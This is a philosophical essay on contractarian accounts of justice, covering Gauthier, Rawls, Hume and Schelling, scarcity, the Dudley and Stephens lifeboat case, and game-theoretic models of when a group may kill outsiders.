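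Gauthier's proviso forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) explains that, for Gauthier, Claudia worsens Laura's position if she leaves Laura with less than Laura could have expected in Claudia's absence. Merely failing to help Laura does not count. So a group that burns its neighbours' crops to gain their land violates the proviso, but a group that ignores a famine next door does not. Gauthier also allows people to worsen someone else's position when they must do so to avoid worsening their own.

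He derives basic rights from this test. Laura could use her own body and abilities even if Claudia did not exist, but Claudia could not use them if Laura did not exist. Claudia therefore may not force Laura to work for her, and she owes Laura full compensation for any losses her activities cause. People may also claim exclusive rights to land, provided this leaves everyone with at least as much as they could have expected before.

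Under the proviso, a group can still get better terms by being better at farming, but not by being better at fighting. In the ten-unit example, the 9 units that the stronger group could keep by killing the weaker one no longer count. Suppose the stronger group could grow 4 units if the weaker group did not exist, and the weaker group could grow nothing alone. The split would then be 7 and 3. If the stronger group could grow nothing and could get those 4 units only by raiding, the split would be 5 and 5.

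The proviso would also forbid the Purples to kill the Greens for their resources, although it wouldn't require a rescue. It is less clear that the proviso applies to them at all. According to Lehning, Gauthier's rights depend on the prospect of mutual advantage, and the Hobbists' whole case is that there is no such prospect.

Gauthier describes a society of masters and slaves to show why the strong should accept the proviso. The masters want to stop paying for coercion, so they offer to free the slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily on slightly better terms. The slaves agree. But once free, they have no good reason to continue, because only the coercion had made the terms worth accepting. Chiotis explains that the masters can have a stable agreement, and save the cost of holding slaves, only if they start from a position that isn't coercive.

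This is a reasonable argument when coercion takes a lot of resources. In the ten-unit example, the stronger group would get 9.5 units by bargaining from its power to kill, and 7 under the proviso if it can grow 4 units itself. Guards would have to use up more than 2.5 units to make 7 the better deal. Even then, the stronger group could kill the weaker one and keep 9. Gauthier's masters have no comparable option, because killing their slaves would end the labour they rely on. His argument therefore protects people much better when the strong need their labour than when they are only an obstacle.

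Gauthier's constrained maximizers would refuse to cooperate on unfair terms, but the stronger group loses only half a unit here if the weaker group refuses. Gauthier says that cooperation without the proviso depends on "ideologies, entrenched historical factors, and differential technologies". He regards these as threats to the equal rationality that an impartial morality needs, but a group with much better weapons may not see that as a problem.

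Lehning has a different objection, that a theory of morals by agreement should not begin with rights nobody has agreed to. In his image, each person arrives at the bargaining table with a knapsack of natural assets that nobody has bargained over. He thinks Gauthier should have added an earlier agreement about rights. This may be more consistent, but the earlier agreement would need its own disagreement point, and the same question would arise again. Lehning also notes that Gauthier gives everyone equal bargaining skill while letting their other talents differ. This looks like an ad hoc way to make the procedure fair.

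### Choosing without knowing who one is

The strong cannot use their strength to get better terms if they don't know they are strong. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing a society's rules while having an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. He argued that a rational chooser would pick the rules with the highest average payoff.

With two groups of equal size, Harsanyi's rule forbids the killing, because it would reduce the total from 10 units to 9 and the average per group from 5 to 4.5. But every division of the full 10 units has an average of 5, so the chooser would be indifferent between an even split and one of 9.5 and 0.5. The rule favours equality only if food is worth more to people who have less of it. Suppose the value of food to a group is the square root of the number of units it has. The average value is then about 2.24 for the even split and 1.89 for the unequal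 one, so the chooser prefers the even split.

Rawls argues that the parties behind the veil of ignorance, who can't rely on such odds, would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. They would therefore choose 5 and 5, and depart from it only to make the worse-off group better off. If unequal shares led people to produce 14 units, the parties would prefer a split of 8 and 6. This is a simplified version of his difference principle, which applies to a society's basic institutions, not to single transactions.

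Either version is much better for the weaker group than bargaining from power, provided the choosers think they might end up in that group. This condition matters for outsiders because if the choosers know they will be Purples, and the veil hides only which ones, the Greens get no protection.

Gauthier has his own version of the veil, the Archimedean point. His chooser doesn't know who she is, but she knows she has some particular set of talents. He argues that she too would choose the proviso, and would want people's shares to reflect what they contribute. He complains that Rawls's difference principle lets less talented people take advantage of more talented ones. Lehning thinks this is unfair to Rawls. In Rawls's view, talents are useful only within cooperation, and the difference principle compensates both sides.

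It is harder to say why a strong party should accept the veil. Scott Alexander points out in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* that a real king knows he is a king and may be happy to keep oppressing people. Rawls can reply that nobody deserves to be born a king, and that principles of justice shouldn't depend on such accidents. I think most people would find that persuasive, but it appeals to a concern for fairness that the king may not have.

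Binmore tries to give the king a different kind of reason. He thinks the veil formalizes the way people already settle what is fair, by imagining themselves in each other's place. On his account, this habit evolved because it helps people choose among equilibria. He therefore considers only arrangements that people would still keep to after learning who they are, and he measures their gains from the status quo. This makes it much easier for a self-interested person to comply, but it also lets the stronger group's power affect the terms. If that group can get 9 units by attacking, it won't keep to an arrangement that gives it 5, so only the one unit beyond those 9 is left to share.

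### The chance of meeting someone stronger

Another argument might persuade the king without relying on a veil. However strong a group is, it may one day meet a stronger one. If it supports a general rule against exploiting the weak, the rule will protect it when that happens. The strong should therefore cooperate with the weak as insurance.

Alexander has a simple model in which this insurance fails. A hundred men are ranked by strength, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can oppress the weaker at no risk to himself. A god enforces all agreements, so nobody has to worry about cheating.

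Someone then proposes a ban on acts of oppression in which the victim loses exactly as much as the oppressor gains, say 1 unit. Mr. 25 would be the victim in about 75 of every 100 meetings and the oppressor in 25, so the ban would save him 50 units. Mr. 99 would lose 98 units. But even he seems to have reason to support a ban on the cruellest acts. If the victim loses 100 units and the oppressor gains 1, Mr. 99 would gain 99 units as the oppressor over 100 meetings but lose 100 in the one meeting where he is the victim.

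Mr. 100 has nobody to fear, so he won't sign anything. Mr. 99 won't sign either, because Mr. 100 is the only man who could oppress him, and he would be giving up his own opportunities for no protection. Mr. 98 then gets no protection from the two men above him, so he also refuses. The same reasoning continues down to Mr. 2, who has no reason to promise not to beat up Mr. 1.

Alexander calls this a stupid result and suggests some changes that might avoid it. One is to make fights partly a matter of luck, so that a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the combined strength of both fighters. If the men's strengths run from 1 to 100, Mr. 100 would lose about 31 per cent of his fights with random opponents. He would then gain from banning any oppression that harms its victims more than about 2.25 times as much as it benefits the oppressors. Another change is to let the weak form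 coalitions, as subjects do when they overthrow a king, although the strong can form coalitions too.

These changes work because they give the strongest man something to fear. Hobbes made the same assumption when he said that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Where that is true, or where nobody can be sure who is strongest, sparing the weak may well be sensible insurance. But it protects a group only if a stronger stranger would spare the group because it had spared others, and the stranger would need its own reason to do so. Alexander suspects that very rational agents could find a basis for keeping such a rule anyway, but admits he doesn't know what it would be. The Purples know of nobody stronger than themselves, so the argument gives them little reason to spare the Greens.

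### Why equal shares usually evolve

People often divide things equally even though bargaining theory allows very unequal divisions. Skyrms's model offers one explanation. Let d, m and h be the fractions of the population who claim a third, a half and two thirds of the good. If people meet at random, their average payoffs are:

- 1/3 for those who claim a third, since their claim is always compatible with the other person's
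- (d + m)/2 for those who claim half, since they get nothing when they meet someone who claims two thirds
- 2d/3 for those who claim two thirds, since they succeed only against those who claim a third.

Each type becomes more common if it does better than the population average and less common if it does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population in which one sixth claim a third, one third claim half, and one half claim two thirds. Their payoffs are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/9, and the average is about 0.19. Those who claim two thirds become less common because they meet too few people who claim a third. Once they make up less than a third of the population, claiming half pays better than claiming a third, and eventually everyone claims half. A newcomer to that population would get only a third by claiming a third, and nothing by claiming two thirds.

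Some populations get stuck at a worse outcome. If half the people claim a third and the other half claim two thirds, both types average a third. A newcomer who claims half gets a share only when paired with someone who claims a third, and so averages a quarter. Fair division therefore can't spread.

Correlated meetings can free a population from this trap. Suppose one meeting in five is with someone of one's own type and the rest are random. Greedy people then meet each other more often, so the two types do equally well only when 62.5 per cent of the population are modest. A rare newcomer who claims half meets another such person in 20 per cent of encounters and a modest person in 50 per cent. The newcomer's claim therefore succeeds 70 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.35, slightly better than the 1/3 that everyone else gets. Fair division can then spread, which helps explain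 why every run with correlated meetings ended in equal shares.

So a habit of equal division could arise among people who never think about justice. But the model doesn't justify the habit, or even show that it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agents in the model have fixed types and can't revise their claims in response to what others demand. A real person who can see that a partner will accept a third has a self-interested reason to ask for two thirds.

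The agents are also equally strong and all belong to one population. Suppose instead that two groups bargain only with each other, and everyone in the first claims two thirds while everyone in the second claims a third. A member of the first group who asked for half would get less than before, and a member of the second who did so would get nothing. Neither has a reason to change, so the unequal division is as stable as an equal one.

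## How does scarcity change what the rules require?

Bargaining theory assumes that the parties have something worth dividing. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice has no source except its usefulness to the public. He imagines different conditions of life, including ones where people have far too much or far too little, and asks whether the rules of justice would still be useful. Philosophers now call the conditions in which these rules are useful the circumstances of justice. They include moderate scarcity and limited generosity, and they make the rules both necessary and possible.

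### Abundance, famine and war

Hume thinks nobody would have thought of justice if nature gave everyone more than they could want. A person who lost something could pick up another just as good. People already don't claim air as property, and in some countries they own water but not land, because land is more plentiful. Perfect generosity would have the same effect, since neighbours who cared about each other as much as about themselves would not need to mark the boundary between their fields.

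At the other extreme, a society is so short of necessities that neither thrift nor work can save most of its members. Hume expects his readers to agree that the strict laws of justice "are suspended" in this case and give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck, a survivor may seize anything that will keep him afloat, whoever owns it. People starving in a besieged city will not die out of respect for the ordinary rules of equity. Those rules exist to keep people secure by preserving order, and when a society is about to perish anyway, breaking them cannot make things worse.

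War is another of Hume's examples, although it need not involve hunger. He calls it a suspension of justice between the warring parties, who see that justice no longer benefits them. The laws of war then replace the rules of justice because they are useful to people in that situation. But if one side observes no rules at all, he thinks the other must also abandon them and make every encounter as bloody as possible for the first aggressors.

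Nobody has anything to complain about in abundance, but a person whose food is taken in a famine has a very serious complaint, even if respecting property would not have saved everyone. Hume treats the two cases as parallel despite this difference. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor, 2014) cites a related objection from the philosopher C. D. Broad, that people applaud equal division in a famine and disapprove of other ways of getting food. Hume's own example supports Broad's objection. He asks whether anyone would call it criminal for a crowd to divide bread equally in a famine, even by force. Probably nobody would, but an equal division is a fair one, so one standard of justice seems to have replaced another.

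### Property or killing?

Most of Hume's examples are about property. Even his virtuous man who falls among ruffians arms himself with a sword and a shield without asking who owns them. Hume also allows starving people to use only the means that "prudence can dictate, or humanity permit". By humanity he means a concern for others that doesn't depend on any convention, so someone allowed to take a neighbour's bread may still have no right to kill the neighbour. But the text isn't entirely clear on this, because the suspension of justice in war covers killing, and the man among the ruffians need not concern himself with those who "no longer merit his care".

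Several commentators have complained that Hume's theory of justice covers little besides property. *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (Cruise, 2020) defends a broader reading and discusses why Hume says so little about violence. Hume remarks in the *Treatise* that an attacker can deprive us of the advantages of our bodies but gains nothing by doing so. Cruise replies that an attacker could gain by cutting off an opponent's arms to win tomorrow's fencing match. Starvation is an even better counterexample, because a starving person can eat a human body.

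The philosopher Jonathan Harrison suggested that the ban on violence belongs to what Hume calls the natural virtues, which come from motives like benevolence and need no convention. Cruise accepts this but thinks the ban is also part of justice. Benevolence doesn't always prevent violence, since a person may feel none towards an enemy, and a politician might have a rival murdered for the public good. A convention against violence gives people a further reason to refrain in such cases.

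If Harrison is right, extreme scarcity does not suspend the ban on killing, because the ban never depended on a convention. On Cruise's view, scarcity might suspend the part of the ban that rests on convention, but benevolence would still give people reasons not to kill. The ban lapses completely only if mutual advantage was the sole reason for it. Some contractarians may believe that it was, but they can't cite Hume in support.

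### Rawls's version

Rawls (1999) adopts Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice* and says he adds nothing essential to it. In his summary, the circumstances of justice hold when people live at the same time in the same territory, make conflicting claims on what they produce together, and have similar enough powers that nobody can dominate the rest. Scarcity must also be moderate, because cooperation would be unnecessary if resources were too abundant, and joint ventures would inevitably break down if conditions were too harsh.

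Rawls does not conclude that people in desperate need may kill. He counts the duty not to harm others among the natural duties, which people owe one another regardless of what they have agreed to, and says that a promise not to kill is normally "ludicrously redundant". He also wants the parties behind the veil of ignorance to choose principles that hold unconditionally. But he adds in parentheses that they always hold "under the circumstances of justice", so it is unclear whether he thinks they still hold in a famine.

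He compares justice with physical courage, which nobody would need if nothing threatened life and limb. The comparison works well for abundance, where nobody needs justice, but badly for extreme want, because greater danger calls for more courage.

Taylor reports a more general criticism by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thinks that writers on the circumstances of justice confuse when people can achieve justice with when they can sensibly ask about it. Taylor replies that these are the same question for anyone who sees principles of justice as solutions to a practical problem. But four people with enough food for three also have a practical problem. They may be unable to satisfy everyone's claims, and the person who goes without can still ask whether the others chose fairly.

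Taylor objects that the standard list leaves out trust. People who could gain from cooperating may still not dare to go first. Taylor therefore proposes a different list: solidarity, limited resources and limited human understanding. Whatever the merits of this list, severe scarcity can destroy trust.

### How scarcity undoes cooperation

Scarcity can make it impossible to reach an agreement that benefits everyone. Suppose Claudia and Laura farm together, and each needs 4 units of food to live until the next harvest. In a normal year they produce 10 units and take 5 each. In a poor year they produce 8, and an agreement is especially valuable because only an even split keeps both alive.

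In a drought they produce 6 units, only 2 fewer than in the poor year. An even split would kill both, and any split that saved one would kill the other. If they fought, each would have some chance of ending up with at least 4 units, so every division leaves at least one of them with a worse chance of survival than fighting. Dividing the food therefore no longer produces a surplus. So a society can be very poor and still be in the circumstances of justice, provided its members can all survive by cooperating.

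Scarcity can also make honesty less worthwhile by lowering the chance that both players survive to later rounds. In Claudia and Laura's repeated exchange, cheating gains a player one unit now and loses her one unit in every later round. Suppose δ is 0.9 in safe times and s is the chance that both survive from one round to the next. A future loss matters only if both live to see it, so the effective discount factor is δs, which must still be at least 1/2 for honesty to be worthwhile. If s is 50 per cent, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low. If payoffs end when either player dies, honesty is then worth about 3.64 and cheating about 3.82. Honesty would be worthwhile only if the two had at least a 56 per cent chance of surviving each round together.

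This result depends on the danger being permanent. If they face a 50 per cent risk for only one winter and are safe afterwards, the expected loss from cheating is

0.45 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5,

which is far more than the one unit gained. Their chance of surviving the winter together would have to fall below about 11 per cent before cheating paid. A short crisis is therefore much less of a threat to cooperation than a long one, at least while the gain from cheating stays the same. But if Laura will starve unless she steals Claudia's grain, she gains her whole future by stealing it. A threat to stop trading with her later can't deter her, because she won't be there to trade.

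### When hardship increases cooperation

Hardship can also increase cooperation. Biologists call this the common-enemy hypothesis and trace it back at least to Peter Kropotkin. The enemy may be a predator, a rival group or the weather. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (De Jaegher, 2019) models two players who can each sacrifice something to help produce or defend what they share. In harsher conditions, one player's effort achieves less alone but more when the other also helps. A lone hunter, for example, has little hope of catching a very large animal, and a pair of hunters loses a lot if one stops trying.

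The following numbers, chosen for illustration, have the same structure.

| Benefit to a player from helping | Mild conditions | Harsh conditions |
|---|---|---|
| If the other doesn't help | 2 | 1 |
| If the other helps | 2 | 4 |

If helping takes 3 units from the helper, neither player helps in mild conditions. In harsh conditions, each player does better by helping if the other helps, so mutual help becomes an equilibrium, although mutual neglect is one too. If helping takes only 1.5 units, each player helps in mild conditions whatever the other does. Harsh conditions then make mutual help less secure, because a player who expects no help won't help either.

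These effects reverse when one player benefits much more from helping than the other. In mild conditions, the stronger player may do all the helping while the weaker player benefits without contributing. De Jaegher finds that greater hardship can then make the stronger player stop helping if the burden of helping is large, or make the weaker player start helping if it is small.

In these models, hardship encourages cooperation by changing the game so that helping becomes the best reply to help, which it never is in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Dying to cooperate* (2021) argues that a game of this kind, the stag hunt, is a better model of the problems human ancestors faced. This may be right for hunting or defence, but the stag hunt doesn't fit a case like Laura's, where she does better by taking the grain even if Claudia is honest.

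Some models find that hardship promotes cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007), in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, argue that harsh conditions make an animal's food supply less predictable, because more of the food it finds is too meagre to be worth collecting. They simulate 20 populations of about 1,500 agents at each of three levels of uncertainty, and find more cooperation where uncertainty is greater. Each agent interacts with one of its ten nearest neighbours. Offspring are born near their parents and inherit their tendency to cooperate, so cooperators often meet other cooperators. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, likewise find that high mortality can help cooperation spread, but only if similar individuals are more likely to meet.

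This is compatible with the survival calculation for Claudia and Laura. That calculation concerns what two people have reason to do, whereas these simulations show which inherited tendencies spread among neighbours who resemble each other. A starving group has no reason, in either kind of model, to spare strangers it doesn't need. If the common enemy is a rival group, hardship may strengthen cooperation within each group while making the groups more dangerous to each other. Only field evidence can show how often this happens.

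### Four people in a lifeboat

After the drought, Claudia and Laura could not divide the food in any way that both would prefer to fighting. In such cases, a lottery may still improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Suppose four people in a lifeboat will all starve unless they kill and eat one of the group, which would guarantee that the other three survive. Drawing lots raises each person's chance of survival from 0 to 3/4. If all four are self-interested and have no other hope, they would agree to this.

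With less certain odds, the calculation also has to include the chance of rescue. Let p be each person's chance of surviving if they kill nobody, and q the chance that the three survivors of a lottery live long enough for a ship to find them. The lottery is worth accepting if

(3/4)q > p.

If q is 0.6, it raises each person's chance from 20 to 45 per cent when p is 0.2, but lowers that chance when p is 0.5.

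Once they have drawn lots, the loser has no self-interested reason to comply. Resisting gives her some chance of living, and there are no later rounds in which the others could punish her. Under Gauthier's original principle, it may be rational for her to submit, because being disposed to keep such agreements gave her the best chance beforehand. But under the test he adopted in 1994, submitting is irrational, because it leaves her no better off than if she had never agreed. Hobbes would let her fight, and Taylor quotes Hobbes's remark that a person can never abandon the right to defend their own life.

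The other three can enforce the result, since they will die if they don't. But they would gain just as much by killing someone the draw had spared, so self-interest gives them a reason to kill but no reason to follow the lottery. If everyone can see who is weakest, the three strongest may prefer to kill that person and raise their own chances from 3/4 to 1. They might hesitate if they expected to need a second victim, because the weakest of the three would then be next. Otherwise, only the weakest person has a reason to insist on drawing lots. The fair lottery therefore depends on the parties being roughly equal in strength, or not knowing who would lose a fight.

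### Dudley and Stephens

Something close to this happened in 1884. In his judgment in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Coleridge, recounts how a storm cast four sailors from an English yacht adrift in an open boat, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They were Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks, and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. They had two small tins of turnips, and on the fourth day they caught a turtle. By the twentieth day they had eaten nothing for eight days.

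On the nineteenth day, Dudley proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused, nobody consulted Parker, and no lots were drawn. The next day, with Stephens's agreement and against Brooks's wishes, Dudley killed Parker, who was lying helpless in the bottom of the boat. All three men fed on his body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker would probably have died before them. It also found no greater necessity for killing him than for killing any of the men.

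The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Coleridge held that the law allows a person to kill an attacker in self-defence, but not an innocent person who poses no threat. He asked who was to judge when killing was necessary, and how anyone was to compare the value of lives. The person who stood to benefit would decide, and in this case the men had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". He also doubted that the killing had been necessary, since a ship might have found them the next day or not at all, and in either case killing Parker would have achieved nothing.

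A lottery would have answered the complaint about choosing the weakest, but the court would probably still have convicted. Coleridge mentioned an 1842 American case in which a court held that sailors had no right to throw passengers overboard to save themselves, on the ground that they should have chosen the victims by ballot. He agreed with the result but called this ground "somewhat strange". He also thought preserving one's own life is not an absolute duty, since soldiers and ships' captains may have a duty to die. In the fuller report of his judgment, he expressly excluded killing in war from the ruling.

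The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison. *Homicide by Necessity* (2013) contrasts such decisions with what it calls the strictly philosophical view that it is better to kill a few people than to let many die. Many philosophers would reject that view, and contractarians don't hold it either. A contractarian asks whether each person had reason to accept the terms, and Parker had no reason to accept them.

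### Did necessity permit the killing or excuse it?

The light sentence suggests that the men had done wrong but deserved mercy. Lawyers distinguish this from having done nothing wrong. In *Life or Death on a Plank*, Marshall defines a justified act as a permissible one, and an excused act as an impermissible one for which the person is responsible but others should not blame or punish them. If extreme want merely excuses killing, the rule against it still holds, but if want suspends the rule, the killing seems to be permissible.

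Immanuel Kant discussed a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can support only one of them, and called him culpable but not punishable. Arthur Ripstein interprets Kant as saying that punishment must be able to deter, and that the state cannot threaten the sailor with anything worse or more certain than the death he already faces. Marshall objects that execution might be worse than drowning because it is shameful. Marshall also thinks that if the law can give the sailor no reason to act differently, Ripstein's argument shows that "the law runs out" in his situation, not that the law excuses him, and people could still judge him morally.

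A suspended rule is probably best understood as one that no longer forbids the killing, because the convention no longer gives anyone a reason to comply. Other reasons may still forbid it. Hume mentions one, humanity, when he limits starving people to what it permits. To conclude that the killing is permitted, a contractarian must also claim that no moral reason against killing exists apart from the convention, which critics of contractarianism deny.

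Even without that premise, it may be permissible to struggle for the plank. In *Two Men on a Plank*, Finkelstein (2001) asks whether two men who reach it at the same moment can have equal and conflicting rights to it. If they can, perhaps each may push the other off, as in Hobbes's state of war. But Parker was not competing with Dudley for anything that could save only one of them, because what Dudley wanted was Parker's body to eat. If Brooks had held Dudley back, most people would say he was protecting an innocent boy, not just that he preferred a different outcome. This is strong evidence that the killing was at best excusable.

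A contractarian could ask instead which exceptions everyone would accept in advance. Marshall discusses a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm, and sees no reason why the hiker should need an excuse. Anyone might be caught in a storm, and a hiker can usually pay for a broken door, so an exception for such cases benefits nearly everybody. People who were equally likely to end up in a lifeboat could also agree to lotteries to decide who dies. But anyone who expected to be the weakest in the boat would reject a rule that let the others kill them.

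Coleridge's question about who is to judge necessity also gives contractarians a reason to be wary of exceptions. If everyone knows that the ban on killing will lapse when the food runs low enough, each person has a reason to strike shortly before that point, and the others have a reason to strike earlier still. The same backward reasoning undoes cooperation when players know which round is the last. A group may therefore be safer if it keeps the ban in force and shows mercy afterwards to those who broke it, as the Crown did. But on this argument killing is wrong because it endangers trust among members of the group, so the argument is a reason to spare a stranger only if killing the stranger would endanger that trust too.

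## When does the account permit killing a member of another group?

Killing a stranger might not endanger anyone's trust. Hobbes also thought that two groups with no common ruler and no covenant between them cannot treat each other unjustly: "where no law, no injustice". But one group may still be making a mistake by attacking the other.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation. He does not conclude that everyone has reason to attack everyone else. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces a similar list (greed, fear and honour) back to Thucydides. Fear is the most troubling of the three, because it can lead people to kill neighbours whose property they don't want. Hobbes imagines people who would be glad to live at ease "within modest bounds", but a few others enjoy conquest and pursue it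 further than their safety requires. The modest people cannot survive for long by defence alone, so they have to attack and gain power too, and Hobbes thinks others ought to allow them to.

Under Hobbes's first law of nature, people should seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it, and turn to war only when they have none. Under his second, they should give up their right to everything if others will do the same, but nobody has to go first and become easy prey. So a group that attacks when it could have had a secure peace acts against reason, even though it commits no injustice. Whether an attack is reasonable therefore depends on what the other group is likely to do, which depends partly on what that group fears.

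### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether this kind of fear can reinforce itself, even among rational people. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either might fire only because he fears the other will shoot him in self-defence.

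In Schelling's model, each side gets a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Both sides therefore like peace best. But each has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or by accident, and both know these chances.

If each side has a 20 per cent chance of making a rash attack, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to each of them and attacking a side that has chosen peace is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If the chance is 80 per cent on each side, peace is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. Peace also fails if only one side has an 80 per cent chance of a rash attack. The reliable side will strike first to protect itself, and the unreliable side, which would have preferred peace, foresees this and attacks as well.

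Schelling had expected to find that small risks grow larger as each side worries about the other's worries. Among people who calculate, he found that the risk either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. If P is the chance that the other side will attack, peace is the better choice as long as

P/(1 − P) < (loss from attacking needlessly) / (loss from failing to attack when the other side does).

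With Schelling's payoffs, both losses are 0.5, so the tipping point is a 50 per cent chance. Small risks can still add up if the two sides take turns deciding whether to attack. A 7 per cent chance of a rash attack on each of ten turns comes to about 52 per cent overall, so the other side does best to attack at once.

Fear grows more gradually when people shoot out of nervousness. The man sees that the burglar is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which makes both more likely to fire. Schelling regarded this as physiology more than reasoning, but it may describe many real confrontations fairly well.

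### Two bands in a valley

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how fear, scarcity and strength affect the case for killing outsiders. Two bands share a valley that yields V units of food a year. If they keep the peace, each gets half the yield plus 2 units from trading with the other, or V/2 + 2. A band that gets less than 6 units a year dies out and has a payoff of 0. Each band values next year's food at 0.9 times this year's, as Claudia and Laura did in safe times, so a steady yearly payoff is worth ten times one year's payoff in total.

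A band can also try to wipe out the other and take the whole valley, though it would then have nobody to trade with. A band loses 10 units by attacking, and a surprise attack has a 0.7 chance of success. If it fails, the defenders wipe out the attackers and keep the valley. If both bands attack, each loses 10 units and has a 0.5 chance of winning.

At V = 10, peace gives each band 7 units a year, worth 70 in total. The whole valley would be worth 100, so a surprise attack has a payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. The table gives one band's payoffs at three levels of yield.

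| Yearly yield | Both keep the peace | This band attacks by surprise | The other attacks by surprise | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| V = 7 | 0 | 39 | 21 | 25 |
| V = 5 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

At V = 10, a band does best to keep the peace if it expects peace and to attack if it expects an attack. If the neighbours attack with probability p, waiting is worth 70 − 40p and attacking is worth 60 − 20p. Waiting is therefore best only if p is at most 1/2. Schelling's rule gives the same answer, because attacking needlessly loses 10 units, as does waiting when the neighbours attack.

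Trade does a lot to protect the neighbours from attack. In an ordinary repeated exchange, a cheated partner can retaliate by refusing to cooperate in future, but a band that has been wiped out can't, so its killers lose only the future trade with it. At V = 12, both bands could survive on an even share without trade, but peace would then be worth 60 and a surprise attack 74. With trade, peace is worth 80. Gauthier's Purples and Greens have no trade to lose, which is a large part of why the Greens are at risk.

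A richer valley is also harder to share safely in this model, because the valley's value rises while the gains from trade and the losses from an attack stay the same. The highest risk of attack at which peace is still worthwhile is 70 per cent at V = 8, 50 per cent at V = 10 and 30 per cent at V = 12. Above V = 15, attacking is better even if the neighbours are certain to keep the peace. This result depends on assuming that each extra unit of food is worth as much as the last. A well-fed band would probably value a second valley's worth of food much less than the first, and might not risk its members' lives for it.

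### How fear spreads

The model gives the attacker a large advantage from surprise, and there is some reason to think real attackers have one. In *Groups in Mind*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides point out that people cannot carry their weapons all the time, so an ambush catches them much weaker than they would be in an open fight. They think this has favoured raids and first strikes wherever conflict is likely.

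A band can therefore benefit from making its neighbours harder to surprise, perhaps by giving them watchdogs. Suppose watchdogs reduce the success rate of a surprise attack from 0.7 to 0.6. A band whose neighbours surprise it then has a payoff of 40, the same as if both had attacked. Waiting is never worse than attacking, so neither band has reason to attack out of fear. Schelling gives a similar example of two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

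Schelling assumed that both sides know how likely a rash attack is. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) studies players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. It finds that in a stag hunt, the kind of game the bands face at V = 10, each player is more inclined to attack the more likely the other is to attack. If the players knew each other's payoffs, peace and war would both be equilibria, but under some kinds of uncertainty only one equilibrium remains.

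The valley illustrates how that happens. Suppose each band knows its own cost of attacking, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 19. A negative cost means that the band enjoys raiding. If the neighbours attack with probability p, a band does better to attack when its own cost is below 20p. One band in twenty enjoys raiding and attacks in any case. That 5 per cent risk leads bands with costs below 1 to attack too, which raises the risk to 10 per cent. Bands with costs below 2 then attack as well, and so on until every band attacks.

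Nineteen bands in twenty would have preferred peace if they could have counted on it. Their average cost is 9.5, only slightly below 10, and at a cost of 10 peace was the better choice even when the risk was as high as 50 per cent. This is Hobbes's argument about modest people and lovers of conquest, and it requires only that bands be uncertain, not nervous. But the spiral isn't inevitable. If costs ranged from −1 to 29 instead, fewer bands would be close to attacking, and the risk would settle at 10 per cent.

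*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a handbook chapter on the economics of conflict, makes a related distinction between public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, and private ones, which can lead to "conflict traps". If that is right, two groups have much better prospects when each can find out what the other believes than when they can only guess.

### When the valley can feed only one band

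At V = 7, an even share plus trade gives each band 5.5 units, and both starve. Attacking is now better whatever the neighbours do. Its payoff is 39 instead of 0 if they are peaceful, and 25 instead of 21 if they attack. Both bands do better if both attack than if both keep the peace, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The same scarcity exists whenever the valley yields at least 6 units but less than 8, which is enough for one band but not for two.

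Both could do better still by drawing lots for the valley. The winners would keep it, and the losers would leave without a fight and starve. Each band would have an even chance of a payoff of 70, so the lottery is worth 35 to each beforehand. Drawing lots for the right to make a surprise attack would be worth only 30, the average of 39 and 21. Drawing lots for the valley is better because neither band loses the 10 units that an attack uses up. Two self-interested bands would therefore agree to it, as the four people in the lifeboat would.

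But once the bands have drawn lots, the losers have no reason to leave. They get 0 if they leave, 39 if they attack winners who trust them, and 25 if both bands attack. The winners can work this out, so they have reason to attack as soon as they win, and each band's expected payoff is again 25.

A promise to leave would not help. Hobbes writes that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word" and that promises bind only through fear of the consequences of breaking them. A band that is about to starve has nothing worse to fear. Hobbes also thinks that people give up rights only to secure their lives and the means of living, so he would probably deny that anyone could bind themselves to starve. A third party with enough force could make the lottery work by protecting the winners. Without one, the bands can identify terms that both would accept beforehand, but neither can rely on the other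 to keep them.

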